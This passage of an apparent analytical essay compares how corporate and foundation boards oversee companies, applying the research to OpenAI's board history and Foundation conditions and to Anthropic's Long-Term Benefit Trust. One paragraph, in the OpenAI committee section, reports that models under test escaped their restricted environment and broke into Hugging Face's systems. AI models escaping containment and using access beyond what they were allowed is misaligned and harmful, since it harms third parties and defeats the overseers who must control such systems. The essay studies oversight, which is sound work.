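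Cremers and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of constant differences between companies but not of changes that coincide with the new rule, such as a new strategy or a decline in the company's main market. Amihud and colleagues therefore split the period in two, and the positive effect disappeared. But the full sample contained only 358 changes to or from a staggered board, so each half had few cases, and the result is weak evidence that staggered boards never matter. Amihud and colleagues think the rule helps some companies and harms others, which can produce an average effect near zero.

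The entrenchment index has a similar problem. Amihud and colleagues confirmed that companies with more of the other five provisions were worth less, but found this puzzling because those provisions do little to stop a takeover. For example, any board can adopt a poison pill after a bid arrives, so having one in advance adds almost nothing. The provisions may be more common at badly run companies. A struggling company might also offer a golden parachute to a good manager who would otherwise refuse the job.

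Researchers have therefore studied cases where legislators or courts, rather than companies, changed the rules on staggered boards. In 1990, after a British company made a hostile bid for a local one, Massachusetts required its public companies to have staggered boards unless their boards opted out. L. Mick Swartz found that the law had no significant effect on the share prices of companies that had lacked staggered boards. Robert Daines, Shelley Xin Li and Charles Wang later found that it raised Tobin's Q at younger, innovative companies, apparently through more spending on research and equipment. Two Delaware court rulings in 2010 changed how well staggered boards protected companies against takeovers. Alma Cohen and Wang concluded from the market's reaction that staggered boards lowered company value, but Amihud and Stoyan Stoyanov found no significant effect after adjusting the data and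 method.

Bebchuk's Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard targeted 129 S&P 500 companies, and 121 of them gave up their staggered boards. Cremers and Sepe reported that the targeted companies then lost value, mainly those with high research spending. Bebchuk and Cohen replied that the same results, properly interpreted, gave some support for abolishing staggered boards.

The favourable findings mostly concern innovative companies that spend heavily on research, as frontier AI companies do. The case for stable boards therefore deserves to be taken seriously, but higher research spending is an odd sign of success for a body that may need to slow research down. Amihud and colleagues also excluded companies with dual-class shares, which give some owners extra votes, and many of these companies have control structures that most resemble those of AI companies. A staggered company board can obstruct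 a hostile bidder, but it can also obstruct an overseeing board that has to wait for directors' terms to end before replacing them.

### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, asked whether directors go easy on a chief executive who had a say in their appointment. To measure how many directors had joined under the current chief executive, they defined

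co-option = number of co-opted directors / number of seats.

A second version weights each director by years of service, since new directors may have less influence. Suppose three co-opted directors have served one, one and two years, and two earlier directors eight years each. Co-option is 3/5, or 0.6, but the weighted version is 4/20, or 0.2.

The data covered roughly 1,500 large, medium-sized and small listed American companies from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent in the usual sense, meaning they had no job or significant business ties with the company. But 47% of directors had joined the board after the chief executive took office, and only about a third were both independent and already on the board when the chief executive started.

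Chief executives usually become more likely to lose their jobs after their company's shares do badly. This link weakened by almost two thirds when co-option rose by one standard deviation, or about three seats on a ten-seat board, and it nearly disappeared on fully co-opted boards. The same increase in co-option was associated with about 7% more pay for the chief executive, or $345,000 a year, without a stronger link between pay and results. Moving from no co-opted directors to a fully co-opted board was associated with about 22% more pay and a 10% rise, relative to the average, in investment in buildings, equipment and other physical assets.

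Independent directors who joined the board before the chief executive took office were tougher than co-opted directors, meaning those who joined afterward. Among co-opted directors, the independent ones were no tougher than the rest. As a chief executive's tenure lengthens, independent newcomers replace the earlier independent directors, so the board's supervision weakens even though it looks just as independent on paper.

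Companies rarely admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which must include some people who left by choice. They found that these departures were less closely tied to poor results at companies with higher co-option. This does not mean that chief executives with co-opted boards were safer in general. The main estimates show more of these departures at companies with higher co-option, probably in part because co-option builds up until the chief executive leaves.

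Successful chief executives may also gain higher pay and more say over the board. In a 1998 model by Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach, the chief executive bargains with the board over new directors, some of whom dislike monitoring more than others. Good results make the chief executive harder to replace and so better able to demand directors who will monitor less, while poor results strengthen the board. A board can therefore lose its independence gradually, through appointments that each look like a reasonable concession to a successful chief executive.

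To separate cause from effect, Coles and colleagues used a 2002 change in stock exchange rules that required boards to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies that fell short added new independent directors, which raised co-option because they all joined under the sitting chief executive. The results for dismissal and pay held up, although the evidence on dismissal was weaker. The result for investment was no longer statistically significant. Trying to repair an overseeing board by adding independent members could likewise make it friendlier to the chief executive, if the chief executive has influence over who is chosen.

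An earlier study by Anil Shivdasani and David Yermack (1999) examined that influence more directly. As Coles and colleagues describe it, the study counted chief executives as involved in choosing directors if they sat on the nominating committee or if the company had no such committee. Chief executives on the committee tended to appoint fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with ties to the company. The measure doesn't count chief executives who suggested names only informally.

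Later researchers disagree about whether co-option is harmful. Ghafoor, Yousaf and Li (2024), in *Co-opted Boards and Corporate Cash Holdings*, found that companies with more co-opted directors held more cash, and interpreted this as managers acting in their own interests. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-option to more innovation. The proposed explanation is that managers take more risks with new ideas when a failure is less likely to get them fired. In both accounts, a co-opted board gives the chief executive more freedom. That may suit shareholders in a drug or software company, but a board that oversees a frontier AI company exists partly to limit that freedom when the risks fall on the public.

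Co-option, the share of board members who took office after the chief executive, does not work well as a measure at a company whose founder still runs it. Every trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust took office after the company's chief executive, so co-option there is 100% regardless of how deferential the trustees are. Knowing who first proposed each trustee would be more informative than knowing when they were appointed.

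### Board size

In 1996 Yermack reported that companies with smaller boards had a higher Tobin's Q, using a sample of 452 large American industrial companies from 1984 to 1991. A common explanation is that members of large groups leave the work to one another and find it harder to criticise the chief executive. In 2008 Coles, Daniel and Naveen challenged the general rule, finding that complex companies, which need more advice, tended to do better with larger boards. Companies also choose their own board size, so, as in research on staggered boards, it is hard to tell whether the board causes the difference in performance.

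In the later data on co-option, board size had no clear link with chief executives' pay or forced departures. Boards in that sample averaged between nine and ten seats, so the research offers little evidence about an overseeing board of five.

### Foundations that own companies

Industrial foundations are the closest established equivalent to the bodies that oversee AI companies. These nonprofits own and control businesses, mostly in Northern Europe, and typically have self-perpetuating boards. According to an overview published by Carlsbergfondet, the Danish foundation that controls the brewer Carlsberg, nobody can inherit such a foundation or divide it up, and its board must serve the foundation's purpose. That purpose often includes developing the company over the long term as well as charitable giving.

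Standard economic theory predicts that foundation-owned companies will waste money, because they have owners whom nobody can replace and who have no personal stake in profits. In *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, Hansmann and Thomsen note that earlier studies found these companies about as profitable, on average, as companies with ordinary investors. They compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies to see why some did better than others.

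Hansmann and Thomsen examined "managerial distance", meaning how separate the people who govern the foundation are from those who run the company. Companies performed better when the distance was greater. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a distant board sees the company's choices roughly as they would be presented to outside owners who want a profit, and so judges them more like an owner than a colleague, which is the "virtual ownership" of their title. But foundations choose how closely to involve themselves, and one may step in when its company is in trouble, so poor performance could also reduce the distance.

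This result supports having different people on the two boards. OpenAI is a concern because most members of its Foundation's board also sit on the company's board. But if the proposed explanation is right and distance leads trustees to think like profit-seeking owners, a separate board that receives mainly financial reports may protect the company's finances while neglecting its mission. Such a board would need its own information about dangerous capabilities and safety tests.

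In another study, Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less, survive longer and replace their managers less often. They present this as evidence of long-term thinking. Infrequent replacement could equally be a sign of weak supervision, since a count of departures doesn't show whether the managers who stayed were good. Comparing departures with results, as Coles and colleagues do, would be a better test.

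*Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews evidence from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States and judges foundation ownership financially sustainable and socially responsive. It adds that success requires good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted". Founders tend to hand over companies that are already doing well, which makes the foundations' record look better. Because many foundations' purposes include the company's prosperity, their boards seldom have to choose between profit and mission.

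### The Novo Nordisk board in 2025

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls most of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker behind Wegovy, and recently used that power over the company's board on an unusual scale. Jacobsen (2025) reported in *Novo Nordisk Chair Helge Lund and six other board members* that the company removed its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, in May 2025 over fears that it was losing its early lead in obesity drugs. On October 21, seven of the board's twelve directors, including its chair, Helge Lund, announced that they would leave.

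The two sides agreed that the board needed new members but not on how many or how soon. American Pharmaceutical Review's *Novo Nordisk Board Shakeup After Governance Dispute with Foundation* reports that the foundation wanted much broader changes than Lund did. The foundation proposed its own candidates the same day, with Lars Rebien Sørensen, who led the foundation, as the company's new chair (Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2025). Shareholders elected Sørensen on November 14, according to Novo Nordisk (2025), 24 days after the announcement.

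Four directors elected by employees stayed, as did Kasim Kutay, whom Novo Nordisk (2025) did not class as independent. When Mikael Dolsten, one of the foundation's candidates, dropped out, the foundation did not name a replacement. It left the incoming board to find two more candidates for the annual meeting in March 2026 (Novo Nordisk, 2025). The directors the foundation had chosen would therefore help to choose the next ones.

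By the test for capture, this looks more like an owner using its votes to deal with a commercial problem than like capture. The foundation acted openly, through an election, after a fall in the share price, and there is no sign that it abandoned its purpose. But the change sharply reduced managerial distance, because Sørensen, the company's chief executive from 2000 to 2016, now led both the foundation and the board it was supposed to supervise. BioSpace's *Novo Foundation Replaces Pharma's Board, Revealing Deep Divisions Over Leadership* reports that Sørensen planned to stay as chair for two or three years and told investors that the foundation did not want to govern this way long term.

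An overseeing board that can replace most of a company's directors in under four weeks has real power, which its founders usually want. But the other shareholders could not have outvoted the foundation if it had been wrong about the company, or if a faction had already captured the foundation.

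## OpenAI: how its board changed hands and what replaced it

OpenAI's nonprofit board had the power to change who ran the company, but its dismissal of Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 lasted only five days. The board's rules allowed four people to dismiss him, but staff, money and computing power had more to do with the reversal than those rules did.

### From nine directors to six

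Under the bylaws OpenAI filed with the US tax authorities in 2016, when it applied for tax-exempt status, the directors elected and removed one another and set the number of seats. A majority could also act by written consent, without a meeting. The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* likewise reports that a majority could add or remove members. OpenAI had not published a later version of the bylaws, so outsiders could not check whether these rules still applied in November 2023.

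Delaware's default rule requires every director to sign a written consent. OpenAI's bylaws required only a majority, so a majority could make a decision before the other directors knew anything was happening. The bylaw may not have been valid, because Delaware lets a nonprofit depart from the default in its charter, and this rule was in the bylaws.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Reid Hoffman, a venture investor, and Shivon Zilis, an executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink, left in March. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in the summer after starting a presidential campaign. That left six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were founders who worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at a policy centre.

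The six directors could not agree on whom to appoint to the empty seats. Under Delaware's default rule, an appointment needed four votes, so neither the three founders nor the three outsiders could have filled a seat on their own. Altman objected to a paper Toner had co-written that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. Toner has since said that Altman tried to persuade other directors to remove her. Without her, the founders would have outnumbered the outsiders three to two.

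On November 17, Sutskever, one of the founders, joined the outside directors D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner in dismissing Altman and removing Brockman from the board. Fortune (2023) reports that Brockman, who chaired the board, did not know about the meeting on Altman in advance. Four votes were a majority on the six-member board, but they would have needed a fifth on the nine-member board of early 2023. The three departures had therefore made the dismissal easier, although nobody seems to have planned them for that purpose.

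The majority was also thin, because without Sutskever the others would have had only three of six votes. Removing Altman and Brockman from the board fixed that weakness. When Sutskever changed sides three days later and signed the staff's letter calling for Altman's return, the other three still had three of four votes. Under the board's own rules, they had reached lock-in, because they could lose an ally and keep control.

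### How the dismissal came undone

Investors had no vote, and OpenAI's directors could fire its CEO, Sam Altman, without approval even from Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into the company (Confino, 2023). But OpenAI depended entirely on Microsoft's data centres to train and run its models. Fortune (2023) argued that relying on one company for most of its cash and computing had "essentially" handed Microsoft control, even though no governance document gave it any.

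Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow. This made the staff's threat to resign much more credible, since nearly all of them could have continued similar work on the same computers. The directors could keep their seats but risked overseeing a company with almost no staff.

During the negotiations, OpenAI had two interim chief executives, Mira Murati and Emmett Shear. The agreement brought Altman back as chief executive but not, at first, as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left. The outgoing directors had negotiated over who would succeed them, so the change was compatible with a rule that directors choose their successors, which can be satisfied even when directors choose under threat.

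That June, Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." After his return, the philosopher Toby Ord said in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* (Guest and Meaker, 2023) that the board had turned out to be unable to fire him, "and that was bad".

### What the directors knew

Several people involved testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, not from the company. Another director who had voted for the dismissal described a "toxic culture of lying", according to Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies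 About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Murati testified that Altman did not always tell the truth.

Zilis, who had left the board eight months before the dismissal, testified that the whole board had been extremely concerned about the lack of communication over ChatGPT. Lopatto and Field report that Zilis also recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which Zilis took to mean complete control. Some caution about Zilis's testimony is reasonable because Zilis has children with Musk, who runs a competing AI company. OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor. But Toner, who had no comparable tie to Musk, gave a similar account of the ChatGPT launch.

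If their testimony is accurate, the board had a serious problem before anyone discussed a dismissal. Whatever its voting power, a board cannot decide whether a major release is safe if it learns about the release from social media.

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, which published a summary in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It attributed the decision to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Altman rejoined the board on the day OpenAI published the summary.

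The review is useful evidence, but OpenAI published only a summary, and the directors who received it owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. The review's distinction between trust and safety is also less clear than it sounds, because directors who depend on the chief executive for information about safety can't supervise it if they don't believe that information.

### Capture or correction

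Verfassungsblog (2026), a site for debate on constitutional law, treats the episode as the failure of a structure meant to restrain the profit motive. In its account, pressure from Microsoft forced the board to resign within days. That fits the idea of outside capture but understates the staff's role. Bloomberg Government attributes Altman's return to the employees' protest, and without that protest Microsoft would have had less leverage.

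Others think the board made a bad decision that more sensible people corrected. Governance experts told Fortune (2023) that the board had failed at the basic task of arranging an orderly change of chief executive. At the trial, some witnesses blamed poor legal advice, while experts interviewed by Atkins (2026) thought poor governance was a more likely cause. The staff's near-unanimous support for Altman is also some evidence for this view, because they knew him and the company far better than outsiders did. But employees had jobs and shares to protect, as did Sutskever, whose vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, according to evidence unsealed before the trial.

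The two explanations are compatible. The directors gave almost no public reasons for the dismissal, so staff and investors who opposed it had little to argue against. But correcting a hasty dismissal required only reinstating Altman. The settlement also replaced most of the directors who had tried to hold him to account, which looks like capture.

Whether the events of 2023 amounted to capture in the full sense depends on what the new board did later. The strongest evidence that they did is OpenAI's December 2024 proposal for a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. In agreeing to it, the board was agreeing to give up the oversight it existed to provide. OpenAI said it needed a more conventional structure to raise capital, which may well have been true, and it abandoned the proposal in 2025 after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened.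 The evidence for outside capture of the 2023 decision is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence for lasting capture of the board is weaker.

### The conditions of October 2025

The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes a review that lasted more than a year and ended with conditions. OpenAI accepted similar conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). That agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it.

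The OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors as long as it holds special shares called Class N stock. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself, or weaken the rights attached to the Class N stock. It also needs approval to create new shares that vote in director elections, with an exception for one existing class of stock. These approval rights protect the Foundation well against investors who might try to dilute its power by issuing themselves votes.

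Shareholders do have one way to interfere. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign behind the earlier open letter, a two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove a company director. The other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. At the time of the restructuring the Foundation held 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal, the other shareholders needed

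(2/3) / 0.74 ≈ 0.90,

or about 90% of everyone else's shares. Microsoft's 27% stake meant that they could not succeed without Microsoft. Even a successful vote would leave the Foundation to choose the replacement, so this power is more useful for frightening directors than for taking over the board.

The greater weakness is that the California agreement lets the Foundation's board decide to give up the Foundation's Class N stock. The Foundation must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but the agreement doesn't provide a veto.

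### Who controls the Foundation

The conditions cover the Foundation's control of the company in detail but contain almost nothing about who controls the Foundation. Its directors still choose their own colleagues without outside approval. If they have kept the 2016 rules, any six of the 11 can remove the other five, or add seats and fill them, by written consent without a meeting. With a majority quorum of six, four votes could be enough for an ordinary decision. The same majority would choose the company's directors and decide whether to keep the Class N stock.

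Most of the current directors owe their seats to the board that took over after Altman's return. According to Inside Philanthropy, the only current directors who were on the board when it dismissed Altman are D'Angelo and Altman himself, who returned to the board in 2024. The other nine joined after the dismissal had failed, knowing what had happened to the last directors who challenged the chief executive. They may still be excellent overseers, and some have strong records in security or public health.

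The board has also grown. In June 2026 it had eight members: Taylor as chair, Altman, D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. In July, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY joined both the Foundation's board and the company's (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano's appointment to the Foundation's board in September brought the total to 11.

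Only Kolter and Christiano serve on the Foundation's board without also being company directors. The attorneys general had required at least two such members within a year. California's wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", suggested that someone already on both boards would leave the company's board. OpenAI had also described the change as a current director "transitioning" to the Foundation alone. It instead appointed Christiano, who was new, so no existing director had to give up a company seat. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page that is otherwise very critical, accepts that this appointment met the requirement about six weeks before the deadline.

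A minimum number of separate directors is weaker than a minimum share, because OpenAI could add more shared directors without breaking the condition. Two separate directors would have been a quarter of a board of eight, but they are only 18% of a board of 11.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and make sure its mission and business advance together. This argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's meetings know much more about its plans than a separate board would, and the old board's main complaint was that it did not know enough.

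Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, so they are judging themselves when the Foundation considers replacing the company's directors. As Foundation directors they must always serve the mission, but as company directors they may weigh shareholders' interests on most questions and must consider only the mission on safety and security. The conditions require annual training on these duties, which may help a conscientious director recognise a conflict but cannot remove it.

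The independence rule is also fairly weak. Most of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides which relationships are compromising. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so the board easily meets the first part of the test. However, Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that most directors have business ties that could affect their judgement. Vélez and Vince, for example, lead companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. A customer may want a more capable product sooner than a cautious overseer would release it.

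Altman is also harder to dismiss than he was in 2023. Shopifreaks (2026), an e-commerce newsletter, describes a trial document by David Schizer, a law professor who testified as an expert for Musk. According to the document, bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

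The company's board now has eight non-employee directors, so dismissing Altman takes six votes and three allies can prevent it. The newsletter's count in May was two allies, which would be right for the seven-member board of that time if Altman's own vote counted. The Foundation can also replace directors who refuse to dismiss him. The table assumes that the Foundation still decides by simple majority, that every member votes, and that Kolter and Christiano both favour dismissal.

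| Altman's allies among the eight | Votes for dismissal on the company's board (six needed) | Votes to replace company directors on the Foundation's board (six needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, enough | 8, enough |
| 3 | 5, too few | 7, enough |
| 4 | 4, too few | 6, enough |
| 5 | 3, too few | 5, too few |

The Foundation can therefore overcome the two-thirds rule when Altman has three or four allies. If the nine shared directors were the Foundation's whole board, four allies could protect Altman on both boards. The Foundation's two separate seats raise that number only to five. In practice the difference between the two routes may be smaller, because directors would have to remove colleagues from one board while still serving with them on the other.

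Schizer also testified that selecting and evaluating the chief executive is one of a nonprofit board's most important responsibilities, and that the board should dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, Piedmont Exedra reported. A supermajority rule can be sensible for such a disruptive decision, and it might have prevented the chaos of 2023. But if a two-thirds vote of non-employee directors had been required then, the three outsiders could have dismissed Altman on their own, because all three founders were employees. The rule protects the chief executive more as the board gains outside directors who are friendly with management.

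### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation's clearest power over OpenAI's models belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. Roth reported in *OpenAI has a new safety team* that Altman was one of the committee's leaders when OpenAI formed it in May 2024. By September 2024 the company had made it an independent oversight committee, and The Verge noted that Altman was no longer a member.

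The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can require changes or stop a release even when a model's measured risks are below the thresholds in OpenAI's own rules. The conditions also require a contract that in effect gives the committee the right to approve the company's safety and security decisions. The committee's chair, Kolter, cannot be a company director, but he may attend all the company's board and committee meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

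Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That claim was odd even then, since the 2023 dismissal was an attempt to do so, and there is now more evidence against it. In testimony quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back.

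Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the testimony referred to, how serious the concerns were, or whether the delays lasted days or months. Even so, a committee that can delay a single model may find its power easier to use than a board whose main power is to dismiss the chief executive, because staff are unlikely to resign together over a postponed release.

The committee's powers are less protected than they appear. Much of its authority comes from an unpublished document that the nonprofit's directors signed in September 2024, and OpenAI has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security". The agreement with California requires the Foundation to give the state notice before it makes a material change to the committee's authority. But it has no rules on the committee's size, who its members are apart from the chair, or when the board may replace them. A majority of the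 Foundation's board could therefore appoint less demanding members without changing any of the committee's written powers.

Christiano's appointment moved the membership in the other direction. The OpenAI Foundation put Christiano on both its board and the committee, and made Christiano a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing frontier models for the US government. That experience may make Christiano better able than most directors to notice when a safety report leaves something out. Christiano kept the government post but, in that role, will not take part in matters involving OpenAI or in any model evaluations.

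A part-time committee also needs staff. The company must give the Foundation the people and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Yet in September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, had testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". If the chair sees the Foundation's role that way, the Foundation may not ask for the help it is entitled to.

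OpenAI disclosed that in July 2026 models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of the company's AI agents took part, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Employees had seen warning signs as early as May but had not understood them. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these signs. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation, but its power to stop a release does little to prevent harm during testing.

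The Foundation also has a financial reason to prefer fast growth. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement warned that this could bias the committee's decisions on releases. Because the Foundation can spend the money on its charitable work, a director could sincerely believe that a profitable release serves the mission both directly and by funding that work.

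### Plans for a stock market listing

OpenAI confirmed in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a listing in the United States (The News International, *OpenAI files for IPO, eyes debut within next year; report*, 2026). In September, Altman postponed the listing until 2027, saying that going public at that moment would be "ill-advised" (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). Brockman, still OpenAI's president, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026).

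A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but selling new shares would make it easier for other shareholders to remove those directors. If the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 15%, removal would require about 78% of the remaining shares instead of 90%. Public investors could also cite the share price whenever the committee delayed a model. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that both the Class N rights and the committee's contractual powers will survive the listing.

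## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, rule by rule

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $111.50 each (Revell, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*, 2026). The people who bought them gained almost no say over who runs the company, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors and the co-founders have enough votes to choose the other three.

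### What the trust can do

The trust's power comes from a single share, called Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this share generally lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. It pays no dividends and carries no vote on matters that other stockholders decide. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share also has no expiry date.

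*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports from the same filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They advise the company's leaders and have a right to advance notice of a few major steps. Two examples from loops are transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares.

The trust's right to notice does not by itself let it block a decision. The trustees would have to persuade their directors to vote against the plan, or replace them in time. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, overstates the trust's power when it says the trust can block important decisions.

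It is less clear who decides whether to release a dangerous model. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the company board. If managers can decide alone, the trust's directors might hear about a release too late to stop it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. A written power to pause would not settle that, because the people who hold it would have to use it when a pause would lose the company the most money.

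### Five classes of stock

Anthropic separates votes from money more thoroughly than most companies do. Lichtenberg and the prospectus describe five classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
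| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The "general vote" covers nearly everything stockholders decide, including the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Popular AI points out that adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1% would be a mistake, because the two apply to different decisions.

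Founder control alone is common. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg cites. Anthropic differs because its trust can outvote the founders' directors on the company board.

### The trustees and their empty seats

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

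Matheny left in December 2023 and Christiano in April 2024. The other three were the only trustees until June 2025, when Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined in January 2026 and Ben Bernanke that summer, and Bahl and Robinson had left by the autumn. Cuéllar left in August to take a job at Anthropic, so there were again three trustees until Chris Stubbs joined in October.

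| Period | Trustees in office | Empty seats |
|---|---|---|
| September to December 2023 | Bahl, Christiano, Matheny, Robinson, Shah | 0 |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | Bahl, Christiano, Robinson, Shah | 1 |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | 2 |
| August to October 2026 | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah | 2 |
| Late October 2026 | Bernanke, Fontaine, Shah, Stubbs | 1 |

The trust agreement determines how many people held the trust's power in the months when it had three trustees. As of early October 2026, neither that agreement nor a separate voting agreement that the trust had joined was public, according to loops, who urged Anthropic to publish both. The trust agreement can replace Delaware's default rules on how many trustees must agree, who can remove a trustee, and what happens when a seat is empty. The voting agreement might oblige the trust to elect particular directors.

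Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, joined Anthropic's board in May 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, joined in May 2025. The trust had only three members both times. All three had to agree on each choice if the trust counted every seat, including vacant ones, but two were enough if it counted only the trustees in office.

Two allied trustees could also have used the empty seats to gain lasting control. Under the looser rule, they could have elected a third ally to the fourth seat over their colleague's objection, and the three could then have filled the fifth. Their two-to-one majority would have become four to one, which is lock-in, without anyone leaving. Nothing suggests that the trustees split in this way. In 2024 and 2025 they left two seats empty for more than a year, which a faction eager for control would be very unlikely to do.

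With four trustees in office, the wording matters less, because three must agree whether the majority is of four or of five. If the four split evenly, they cannot elect anyone, and the fifth seat could stay empty until one of them changes their vote.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which adds to the risk of capture when there are few of them. Suppose there are three, and the other two decide whether to renew each trustee's term. If a tie ends the term, one colleague can remove a trustee, but if a tie extends it, both must vote against renewal.

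### Who becomes a trustee

Sitting trustees choose new ones "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Cuéllar joined. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the design was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Frazier also said that the founders' part in choosing the original trustees could help preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. By late October 2026, those doubts applied directly only to Shah, the last of the original five still serving. Fellow trustees had chosen the other three, although the company had a say.

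When Christiano left, the trust also lost its best-known specialist in AI safety. Anthropic's prospectus still lists AI safety among the trustees' fields of expertise, but the four trustees as of October 2026 are known for their work in global health, national security, economics and astrophysics. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance and not for AI safety.

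The trustees pick directors rather than test models, and experienced outsiders may do this well. Stubbs, for example, has written about the difficulty of reproducing research done with AI. But the trustees must also notice when their directors accept a weak safety report, which requires technical knowledge of their own or advisers who do not work for Anthropic.

### The directors and the chief executive's casting vote

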